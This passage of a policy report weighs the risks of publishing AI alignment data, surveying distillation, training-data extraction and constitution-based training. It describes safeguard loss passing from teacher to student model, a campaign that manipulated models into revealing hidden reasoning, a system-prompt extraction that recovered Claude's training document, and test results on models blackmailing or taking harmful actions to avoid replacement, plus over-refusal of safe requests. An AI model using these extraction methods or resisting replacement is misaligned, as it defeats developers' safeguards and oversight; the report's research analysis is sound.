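Experiments in which the teacher and student are different models mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass three animal preferences between Qwen and Ai2's OLMo and failed in both directions. For example, Qwen named the cat 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo biased toward cats and 1.2% afterward. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small base models and found some transfer between different models, but it was usually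 slight. Their comparison students learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student ended up more likely to name the animal than every comparison student, and the typical gain in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Trials that beat every comparison student | Median gain in those trials (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
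| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows use Pythia models, and the last pairs Pythia with OLMo.

Even between copies of one model, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it largely vanished when the test was framed with different instructions from those used in training, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagreed, because other ways of constraining the training also strengthened the effect, and training all the parameters could produce it too, given far more data.

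A student model can acquire weakened safeguards from its teacher in the same way it acquires harmless animal preferences. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, suppressed a teacher's tendency to refuse, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a copy of the original model on those answers. In the strongest case, the altered Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The student's increase was therefore (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 61%, of the teacher's. For a Llama student, the figure was up to 32%. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that use tools. Training on filtered data raised their rate of unsafe behavior by 34 percentage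 points, though results varied a lot between training runs.

In these experiments, the student models picked up a loss of caution from their teachers. The experiments don't show that a student can also become more cautious by training on a cautious teacher's answers about cooking or code. This kind of transfer is also of little use to most of the companies accused of distillation, because Kimi and DeepSeek models don't share a base model with Claude or GPT-5. It could be useful for copying an assistant built on an open base model, since a rival could start from the same one.

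### What alignment data would add

These results somewhat strengthen the case for keeping alignment data secret. A rival that trains its model only on the teacher's code and mathematics will copy little of the teacher's safety behavior, and may damage the safety training its own model already has. If the developer released its alignment data, the rival could get the missing examples in one download.

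However, a rival that wanted to copy a model's safety behavior could ask about sensitive subjects as well as harmless ones. If o1-mini's 28,000 answers had averaged 500 tokens each, they would have cost about $140 at the $10 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024. A developer might notice an account that sent thousands of harmful requests, but a rival could spread them over many accounts, as the companies in Anthropic's reports did with their other queries.

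Finding the right prompts takes more work than paying for the answers, but outsiders can do it. *R1dacted* mapped much of an unpublished policy just by asking questions. It listed 96 sensitive subjects, gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed any that other companies' models also classed as harmful, and kept the ones R1 avoided answering. Hasan found that choosing prompts on which teacher and student disagreed worked no better overall than sampling evenly across categories, so a copier may need variety more than inside knowledge.

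Published prompts save effort. Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 hostile questions from a dataset that Anthropic had released and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write safe responses. Adding a few hundred of these to 20,000 ordinary training examples made Llama substantially safer without much loss of ability. The team didn't use the answers in Anthropic's dataset because many were not reasonable refusals, so the safe behavior came from OpenAI's model. They didn't test whether questions from another source would have worked as well.

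Alignment data would probably help most in difficult cases. Bianchi's student models, when trained on too many safety examples, began to refuse innocent questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Zhang's student models couldn't learn from o1-mini's more careful answers. A developer's preference pairs, graders and reasoning about rules might teach these distinctions better than finished answers do, but neither team had such material to test.

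### Whether copied safeguards would be a loss

A rival might not want the developer's refusals, because businesses and researchers who reuse a model often want to set its rules themselves. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups retrained R1 to answer political questions it had avoided, while keeping its ability to reason. A company that would remove a teacher model's refusals has no reason to download the data that produced them, so publishing that data would do the developer little harm.

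If rivals did use the data, many other people would benefit. Developers and officials complain that distilled models spread dangerous abilities without the original models' safeguards. A public set of good refusals, with reasons, would make it easier for a copier to put safeguards back. It would also help small developers that have never distilled anyone's model and can't afford a safety team. A company that warns that unsafe copies endanger the public can't easily argue that helping rivals make their models safer is unacceptable.

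To justify secrecy by the risk of copying, a developer would therefore have to show what it loses when a competitor's model behaves better. The most plausible loss is commercial. Customers dislike an assistant that refuses too much or too little, and a hospital might pay more for a model that answers a nurse's question about doses but refuses to help someone plan a poisoning. If a developer has spent years learning to draw that line, publishing its examples could reduce its sales. But this is a reason to withhold the borderline cases and the graders, not the thousands of plain refusals that any rival could collect or write itself.

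Publishing the data could also help people who want to defeat the safeguards. They could study the examples for gaps, or swap the labels in a set of preference pairs and train a model to prefer the harmful answer. That may be a good reason to withhold some of the data, but this is a risk of misuse, which would exist even if the developer had no competitors.

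## Hidden reasoning and other limits on what an API reveals

A rival that copies a model through its API can learn only from what the developer shows, and during 2026 developers began to show much less. This weakens the reply that rivals can already copy a model through its API. But the new limits apply mostly to reasoning, so they make some kinds of alignment data more valuable to a rival and hardly change the value of the rest.

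### What developers withhold

The Frontier Model Forum calls reasoning traces a prime target for copiers because they reflect how a model reaches its answer. Developers such as OpenAI and Google mainly withhold the full trace and show users a summary instead. These summaries can be quite detailed. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) found that a typical summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had about 590 tokens, a little under a quarter of the length of the full trace.

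Developers also restrict who can use their models. In February Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types copiers had abused most often. OpenAI closes networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Bans alone seem to slow copiers without stopping them. Anthropic found that resellers replaced each account it closed with a new one, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

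### The campaign OpenAI disclosed in September

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a coordinated attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed the activity at the start of July. On July 24 and 25, it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation.

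OpenAI said that the operators had manipulated its models into repeating protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. It fixed the flaw, banned the accounts, and strengthened its sign-up controls and monitoring. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI said other developers' models shared it.

OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more, citing security. The accusation fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot was seeking Claude's reasoning traces in the same months, though Anthropic, like OpenAI, competes with Moonshot.

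The operators may not have collected very much. If each of the 16,000 prompts had produced a trace as long as R1's average training example, the total would have been about 86 million tokens, or 2% of what DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Still, the operators presumably thought the full reasoning was considerably more valuable than the answers and summaries they could get through normal use, or they wouldn't have tried to collect it.

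OpenAI's protection seems to have improved since then. O'Shei reports an internal test in which attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a million attempts would produce 2,000 traces instead of 540,000. But the attackers in this test were six AI models that OpenAI had chosen. The July operators had used a method that OpenAI called novel, and a low success rate against known methods can't rule out that another new method would work.

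### The defenses Anthropic disclosed in October

On October 12, Anthropic described defenses that it estimates cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more exact claim that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". The figure therefore describes Claude's hidden reasoning, and doesn't show that distillers were collecting fewer of its ordinary answers. It also presumably covers only the extraction that Anthropic detected.

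许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers of defense. The first limits access to the models' reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't edit the record of an earlier conversation, and older Claude models can't read the newer models' reasoning. The second is a two-stage classifier that detects and blocks extraction attempts. The third discourages repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block. It has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

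Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean almost 1,000 mistaken blocks per million legitimate requests. Anthropic acknowledged this burden on customers and said that some developers would have to update their software to work with the new restrictions. It also said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Because distillers are paying customers and defenses are expensive, a developer can find it easier to do nothing. Anthropic warned that copiers would move to less protected models unless other companies adopted similar measures.

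Even a 99% reduction might leave a large copier with enough material. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The comparison is rough, because many exchanges would not contain a usable trace and the reduction may have affected some companies more than others.

Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages honest users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them to supervise models that work on their own, since the first sign that something is going wrong often appears in the reasoning.

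### How much the full reasoning helps a copier

Anthropic also measured what copiers gain from full traces. According to 许, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, compared with 71.8% when trained on summarized reasoning. Exact traces also worked better than summaries in OpenAI's comparison.

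Anthropic's result comes closest so far to measuring the added value of release, at least for reasoning traces. If B is the student's score on this test, B(API) is 71.8% and B(API + data) is 80.4%, so publishing the traces would add 8.6 percentage points, or 43 more solved problems. The share of the improvement that the summaries preserve depends on the student's score before training. The summaries produced 58% of the full traces' improvement if the student started at 60%, but only 17% if it started at 70%.

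That calculation assumes the rival trains directly on the summaries. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested whether a rival could do better by having another model write detailed reasoning to fit the answers and summaries. They used GPT-5.4 mini's responses to questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Llama scored 52.4% after training on the reconstructed reasoning, compared with 16.4% after training on the answers and summaries.

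Another test used a small open model, much weaker than GPT-5.4 mini, to reconstruct reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. After training on the reconstructed reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, compared with 19.7% after training on the small model's own reasoning. The answers and summaries therefore seem to have added something the small model could not supply, although Qwen still failed more than two thirds of the problems.

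Llama probably copied less skill than the 36-point difference suggests. Both students had already been through post-training, and training on short answers can damage a model that has already learned to work through problems. Qwen's MATH500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after it trained on R1's answers alone. Zhang and colleagues think Qwen's developer had already optimized it for this test. Llama may have lost even more. Meta reported a score of about 52% on MATH, the larger set that MATH500 samples, when it released this version of Llama in 2024. If that score is comparable, the reconstructed reasoning mainly prevented this damage and added little to Llama's existing ability.

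The reconstructed reasoning also matched the original only roughly. The team tested this on DeepSeek's R1, whose reasoning is public. Reconstructions made with the help of the small open model were 81% as long as R1's traces and scored 53 out of 100 for word overlap with them. Without summaries, the overlap score fell only to 49, so hiding the summaries as well might give a developer little extra protection. The team thinks this score understates how much summaries help, because summaries also make the reconstructed steps more coherent and more often correct.

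Reconstructed reasoning that only roughly matches the real traces may be enough for training. In some cases, student models learned more from it than from the real traces, which contain dead ends and changes of direction. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after the copying could make up for the missing traces. The 8.6-point advantage of full traces in Anthropic's test would therefore probably be smaller against a rival willing to reconstruct the reasoning or add reinforcement learning.

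### Changing the answers themselves

A developer can also alter the visible answers to make them less useful for training. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of such defenses. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant that the Cornell Tech team used. The student trained on answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general tasks. The table summarizes the results, with conversation scores out of 10.

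| Defense | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% in mathematics, 91.5% in programming, 8.20 in conversation |
| Rewording answers as freely as possible | 69.4% in mathematics |
| Replacing 30% of answers with wrong ones | 93.9% in programming, 7.63 in conversation |
| Limiting answers to 512 or 1,024 tokens | At least 93% of the undefended score on every test |
| Removing the reasoning from answers | 31.4% in mathematics, no loss in programming |

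Removing the reasoning was the only defense that had a large effect, and only in mathematics. Code was less affected because a program, unlike a bare number, already contains most of the steps needed to solve the problem. Jiang's teacher had no hidden trace, and the defense removed the working from the answer itself, leaving only the result. Commercial developers usually hide only the trace and still show a worked solution, so hiding the trace should hinder copying less than Jiang's defense did.

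The other defenses failed, but they probably had little improvement to prevent, because the student seems to have learned little mathematics from the teacher. The student scored 67.8% with no defense in place, while the Cornell Tech team measured the same model at 71.2% on essentially the same test without any further training, though the two teams may have scored it differently. The results might also differ when teacher and student come from different model families. On the other hand, Jiang's copier trained on every answer it received, and a more careful one would have checked the answers and removed many of the wrong ones.

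These findings bear on the US agencies' advice to subtly alter the answers sent to suspected copiers. Replacing nearly a third of the answers with wrong ones hardly affected performance in mathematics or programming, the skills that copiers most often want. Scores fell more in conversation, the test closest to an assistant's manner, but only by 0.57 points, and the judge was a small Qwen model. A developer would probably have to corrupt the answers much more heavily to deter a copier, and any honest customer suspected by mistake would get the same bad answers.

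### Which data would restore what the API hides

The new limits add the most value to published reasoning about rules. A model trained on this material writes similar passages before it answers, which users can no longer see. Reconstructing the hidden reasoning may also work less well for conduct than for mathematics. The answer to a mathematics problem rules out most wrong lines of reasoning, but a refusal could have many reasons. A model might decline a question about drug doses because the dose is lethal, because the user appears to be a child, or because the company running the service has limited it to other subjects. A published trace would show which reason the developer wanted the model to act on.

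Rivals could partly replace the hidden reasoning by asking their own models to write reasons based on the principles that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. This might produce sensible behavior without reproducing the developer's decisions in difficult cases. No experiment has compared the two approaches. The tests of hidden reasoning have covered mathematics, science, programming and cybersecurity, but not conduct.

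These limits add much less value to example answers, because a developer can't hide the answers it sells. A rival that had lost all its accounts would benefit more from published answers, but it could also buy logged conversations from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. For most rivals, the prompts would still be the useful part of such a dataset.

Preference pairs would also mostly repeat what the API shows. The preferred answer resembles one the finished model would give. Customers never see the rejected answer, but Chen, Wang and colleagues got good results by using the student model's own answers as the rejected ones.

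Written principles do not depend on access to the API, so the new limits do not change their value. But some rivals have used Claude to score their own models' answers. Closing their accounts cuts off those scores as well as Claude's own answers, which makes a published grader more useful to them.

The law may also treat answers and reasoning differently. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, argues that ordinary outputs are hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can obtain them, but that full nonpublic reasoning chains would be different. A developer could therefore publish example answers and preference pairs without their reasoning and keep most of the protection it gained in 2026, although the prompts would still save rivals some work.

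## Recovering alignment data from a trained model

A rival that queries a model writes its own prompts, so the prompts in the developer's dataset never pass through the API. But the model may have memorized some of them. Language models memorize some of their training text and can reproduce it, which researchers have mostly treated as a threat to privacy and copyright. If a model can reproduce its alignment data too, a developer that releases the model also gives away part of the dataset, even without publishing it.

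### Sampling OLMo 2

To check whether a model repeats its training data, researchers need a copy of that data. Ai2 publishes the data for its OLMo 2 models, so rivals can use it too. Federico Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it for *Extracting alignment data in open models*. Their broad definition of alignment data includes mathematics, reasoning and work with long documents, as well as safety and instruction-following. Most of their tests concern the 939,344 questions and answers that Ai2 used for supervised fine-tuning.

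The method depends on the markers that show a chat model where each message begins. These markers first appear in post-training, so the model associates them with post-training data. The researchers gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's message, and the model generated both a question and an answer. They did this a million times with the 13-billion-parameter version and searched Ai2's dataset for the closest match to each result.

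The number of matches depended on how they defined "closest". The usual method compares wording:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

A test on 100,000 of the model's texts, using the usual cutoff of 0.9, found almost no copying. The team then compared meaning instead, using an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and multiplying two lists together gives a score that reaches 1 for identical texts. With a cutoff of 0.95, this method found at least ten times as much copying.

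In one of the paper's examples, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice question asking for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. Ai2's dataset contains the same question with the same correct option, 5184, but different wrong options. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 for similarity of wording, so the usual test would have missed the match. The model had clearly memorized the question, because it also reproduced a formatting fault in the explanation, where exponents appear as ordinary digits and 6⁴ reads as 64.

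Another pair, which scored 0.95, is a less convincing match. The model's question is about a girl who was 54 inches tall and outgrew her brother, while the dataset's is about a girl who was 55 inches tall and outgrew her sister. The two versions would be equally useful to a rival as training material, but the model has reproduced a type of question here rather than a particular example.

The tenfold figure is also weak evidence of how much of the dataset was recovered, since ten times a negligible amount may still be small. In a sample of 1,000 texts, the closest match scored 0.892 on average, well below the cutoff. Without the user marker, the average was 0.857, so the marker helped, but even fairly ordinary text scored high on this scale.

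The researchers found that the model reproduced some examples much more readily than others. It was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared in its earlier training, or if the dataset contained many versions of it. A rival probably needs these examples least, because they resemble material that is already common. A carefully written borderline request that appears only once is presumably among the hardest to recover.

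### Training a model on what came back

A rival doesn't need to know which texts are real training examples if training on all of them works. To test this, the team generated about 930,000 examples, cleaned them with Google's Gemini 2.5, and used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They compared the result with the same model fine-tuned on Ai2's own dataset.

| Test | What it measures | Ai2's data | Recovered data |
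|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| DROP | Reading passages and reasoning about them | 59.5% | 59.2% |

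The model trained on Ai2's data averaged 50.9%, and the model trained on the recovered data came close at 49.7%, even though the recovered set had about two thirds as many tokens. But the comparison doesn't include the base model or a model trained on an unrelated public dataset. A base model already has most of the knowledge that MMLU and PopQA test, so almost any reasonable fine-tuning set might have produced similar scores on them. Gemini's cleaning may also have improved the examples.

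The one large loss, nearly 16 points, was in following instructions. The researchers suspected that their method had produced too few examples of that kind. Of the eight tests, this one and TruthfulQA, where the score rose by 4 points, come closest to measuring how an assistant behaves. None of the eight measures whether the model refuses the right requests, so the experiment is much better evidence about recovering skills than about recovering alignment data in the narrower sense.

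Barbero's team also unexpectedly recovered data from reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero is an open model trained from a Qwen base model on public questions with checkable answers. When the team prompted it in the same way, it wrote questions, reasoning and answers. Some of the questions, including one about the quotient of two polynomials, matched the training set word for word. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers, not for writing the questions, yet it had made the model more likely to produce many of them. For some questions, the probability rose about a millionfold, from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

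The researchers offer a tentative explanation, which applies to supervised fine-tuning as well, because that usually trains only on the answers too. Let Q be a question and A its answer. A training step of size η moves the model's parameters in the direction g(A), which raises the probability of the answer most quickly. If g(Q) is the direction that would do the same for the question, then

change in log P(Q) ≈ η × g(A) · g(Q)

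The question becomes more likely whenever the two directions overlap. They might well overlap for a mathematics problem, since the solution repeats the problem's numbers and terms.

To test whether the recovered questions were useful, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 public problems. They had the trained model generate 100,000 more problems and used Gemini to remove faulty ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of the generated problems, and this second model recovered most of the first model's performance on four mathematics tests. Again, the team did not compare the generated problems with problems from another source. Sound problems with checkable answers are widely available and might have worked as well.

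### Whether distillation is indirect training on the teacher's data

Barbero and colleagues conclude more broadly from these results that if a model's outputs contain pieces of its training data, a student model that learns from those outputs is partly training on the teacher's original dataset. That would make secrecy less useful, because anyone distilling the model would already be getting some of the data the developer was trying to protect.

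The experiment used an empty message to make the model write questions like those in its training data, whereas in ordinary distillation a rival sends its own questions and collects the answers. Those answers may resemble the ones in the developer's dataset, but they would not normally include the developer's questions.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much memorized text passes from a teacher model to its student. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages of web text, then used it to teach a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. For comparison, they trained another small model directly on the passages. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

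The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the comparison model had not. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each word memorized only 18 of them, while one trained on the teacher's written text, as a rival using an API would do, memorized 50, or about 2.6%. A rival might recover even less, because the researchers prompted the teacher with the openings of its own training passages, which a rival wouldn't have. But they counted only exact matches over 50 tokens, and the OLMo 2 study showed how much such a test can miss. These results for general web text may also not hold for a post-training dataset, which tends to repeat the same kinds of task.

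Machine translation provides some evidence the other way. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that students trained on a teacher's translations memorized more of the original data than models of the same size trained on it directly. Exact matches were 3.4% higher, and a stricter sign of memorization, producing the translation from only part of the source sentence, was 57% higher. Translation may encourage this because the source sentence leaves a model little freedom in what to write.

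A student with access to the teacher's probabilities can sometimes learn far more. In Behrens and Zdeborová's *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (2025), the teachers memorized random data with no pattern from which a student could infer any of it. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for some of the data still gave correct answers on the rest, in some cases all of it. A rival that sees only written answers lacks the probabilities this requires.

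Distillation therefore trains the student on the teacher's data only in a weak, indirect sense. The student learns from answers that the data helped shape, and occasionally from a near-copy of an example. There is no good evidence that a language model's answers to a rival's own prompts contain much of the dataset itself.

### Open and closed models

The method used on OLMo 2 works only if the user controls the markers around each message, as anyone who downloads a model does. With a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT, the developer's software adds the markers, so a user can't normally send the unfinished message that the method requires. Barbero and colleagues say the user would have to imitate the markers, which they think is harder but perhaps not impossible. Closed models can also leak training text by other means. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*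 (2023) showed this with ChatGPT, though it did not focus on alignment data.

Secrecy therefore protects developers least when they release a model but withhold its post-training data. Barbero's team prompted one of Alibaba's Qwen assistants in the same way and got a worked mathematics problem and a programmer's request for help with an error message. Both look like post-training examples, but the team couldn't check whether they were without Alibaba's dataset.

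Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found that different model families tend to write about different subjects when given a nearly empty prompt. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, while Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions. These tendencies hint at what the developers emphasized in training, but they do not necessarily match the proportions of subjects in the training data.

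### The document recovered from Claude

In late 2025, a user recovered a long piece of alignment data from a closed model without controlling the markers. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how Richard Weiss, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, tried to get it to reveal its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Claude sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss at first suspected that Claude had invented it, because he had seen earlier models invent parts of their system prompts. But when he regenerated the response ten times, the only change was one missing parenthesis. An invented text would probably have varied more.

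The recovered document was about 14,000 tokens long. It explained Anthropic's mission and why the company builds a technology it considers dangerous, and described the values and judgment Anthropic wanted Claude to have. It also covered practical matters, such as how skeptical Claude should be when an automated system claims special permissions.

Repeated output shows that a model has memorized something, but not that it has memorized it correctly. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She said the extracted versions were not always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Anthropic had not yet published the original, so outsiders couldn't measure the errors.

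Claude probably remembered this document so well because its training covered it many times. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic trains models on large numbers of generated documents about Claude's principles, and has applied such techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5. The researchers also tested how well models could recall the contents. Ordinary training examples aren't repeated in this way, so recovering one central document is poor evidence that a user could recover hundreds of thousands of separate examples from Claude.

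### What Anthropic published

Askell had promised a full release, and Anthropic published the document as Claude's constitution in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put it at over 35,000 tokens, two and a half times as long as the text Weiss recovered. Anthropic was still revising the document when Weiss found it, so the difference in length doesn't show how much he missed.

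Anthropic released the constitution under a license that lets anyone use it for any purpose without permission, so a rival may train on it. The company evidently thought the benefits of openness outweighed any help to competitors. The earlier leak may have made the choice easier, though Askell said Anthropic already intended to publish the document.

However, the constitution is only the starting point for much of Claude's alignment data. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the text to generate documents for learning the principles, conversations where they might matter, suitable responses, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic did not release this material with the constitution, though it said it hoped to publish more material that would help with training and evaluation. The constitution also leaves some difficult subjects, including medical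 advice and cybersecurity, to more specific guidelines.

Kutasov and colleagues show how much it matters to turn the principles into good examples. They built a small dataset in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote a scenario for each section of the constitution, improved the prompt, drafted a response, and then rewrote the response while referring to the relevant section. The researchers tested the trained models in fictional situations that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The models misbehaved 22% of the time before training, 19% after training on responses without the final rewriting, and 1% after training on the rewritten responses.

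A rival with the constitution would therefore still have to generate and check the examples, but Anthropic has published the steps as well as the text. The finished dataset would save the rival the cost of that work. That cost might not be high for a company with a capable model to write the examples, since the dataset was only about 3 million tokens.

### Training other models on written principles

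Several teams have trained other companies' models on written principles. *Open Character Training* (2025) started with short hand-written constitutions for 11 personas, generated preference pairs and self-descriptions from them, and used these to train small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Such work shows that outsiders can build this kind of pipeline, but the researchers used personas they had written themselves rather than ones recovered from an existing model.

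Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how principles and examples work together. They trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents about different principles, one set explaining certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things and the other explaining the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical examples of those preferences. The first model preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. A rival with only a developer's examples could therefore train a model that copies the choices but learns the wrong reasons for them.

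The same method worked on a more serious problem, models taking harmful actions to avoid being replaced. The team wrote principles for how a model should respond to the prospect of replacement, then tested Qwen models for this behavior.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B, harmful actions | Qwen3 32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
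| Documents about the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents first also cut the number of examples the models needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the kind of example. A secret set of examples is therefore worth less to a rival that already has the principles. The advantage shrank when one of the models trained on a very large number of examples with reasoning, so a rival with plenty of examples might gain less from the principles.

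Li and colleagues wrote their own principles, but Lowet and Kurzeja used Anthropic's in *Constitutional Adapters* (2026). They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 pieces of advice and fiction based on the published constitution, then trained small add-ons for Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Nemotron models of up to 8 billion parameters. They made a second set of add-ons in nearly the same way from a handbook on careful work that didn't discuss values. In their main tests, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the constitution add-ons made the model resist manipulation over several messages about 15 percentage points more often. Subtracting the effect of the handbook add-ons raised the gain to about 30 points, but this stronger version also refused harmless requests 10 to 18 points more often and did somewhat worse at programming and using tools.

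This is the closest anyone has come to testing what a rival could do with Anthropic's published principles. The comparison with the handbook suggests that the constitution made a difference, since the same model wrote both sets of documents. But Lowet and Kurzeja measured whether the models became safer, not whether they came to behave like Claude. They also used Claude to turn the principles into training data. Because Anthropic trains Claude on the constitution, a rival might get similar material by asking Claude for advice on hard dilemmas without supplying the text. Comparing the two approaches would show how much publishing the constitution added to what the API already offered.

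## What open post-training datasets have given other developers

Outsiders can't measure what a company's secret dataset would be worth to a rival, but a few developers have published their post-training data, and others have trained models on it. If such data lets a rival copy a model, those models should closely resemble the publishers' own.

### Anthropic's preference data

In April 2022, almost a year before it released Claude, Anthropic published the preference data behind an early research assistant. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic collected it. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, crowd workers asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the better of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse of the two. Anthropic left them to decide what counted as harmful.

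By 2024, developers had used Anthropic's data to train more than 200 models. Meta used it to help train the reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, but still collected more than a million comparisons of its own. Much of the reuse was unrelated to copying Anthropic's assistant. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's paper and found that fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data to test new training methods or cited the paper as background.

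No study appears to have compared any of these models with Claude. The closest evidence comes from Chehbouni and colleagues, who trained three small, old base models on Anthropic's data. They picked old models because these had little or no safety training, so any caution must have come from the data. They tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous.

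| Base model | Training data | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | All | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | All | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The models learned to refuse, but crudely. These figures overstate how often they refused, because the team identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model apologizes for not understanding the question. GPT-2 also refused unevenly, rejecting 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people.

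The preferred answers explain much of this. The team read about 4,200 of them from the harmless part and found that only 11.8% declined properly or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a usable answer. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred because the alternative was worse. A rival with a better model would already write better answers than most of these. Bianchi and colleagues likewise kept the questions from an Anthropic dataset but not the answers.

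The release is therefore weak evidence about Claude's current data, which Anthropic produces with far better models. It does show that preference data becomes outdated quickly, because the comparisons record which of two answers from a 2022 model was better and contain little information about how a good assistant should answer.

### LIMA's thousand examples

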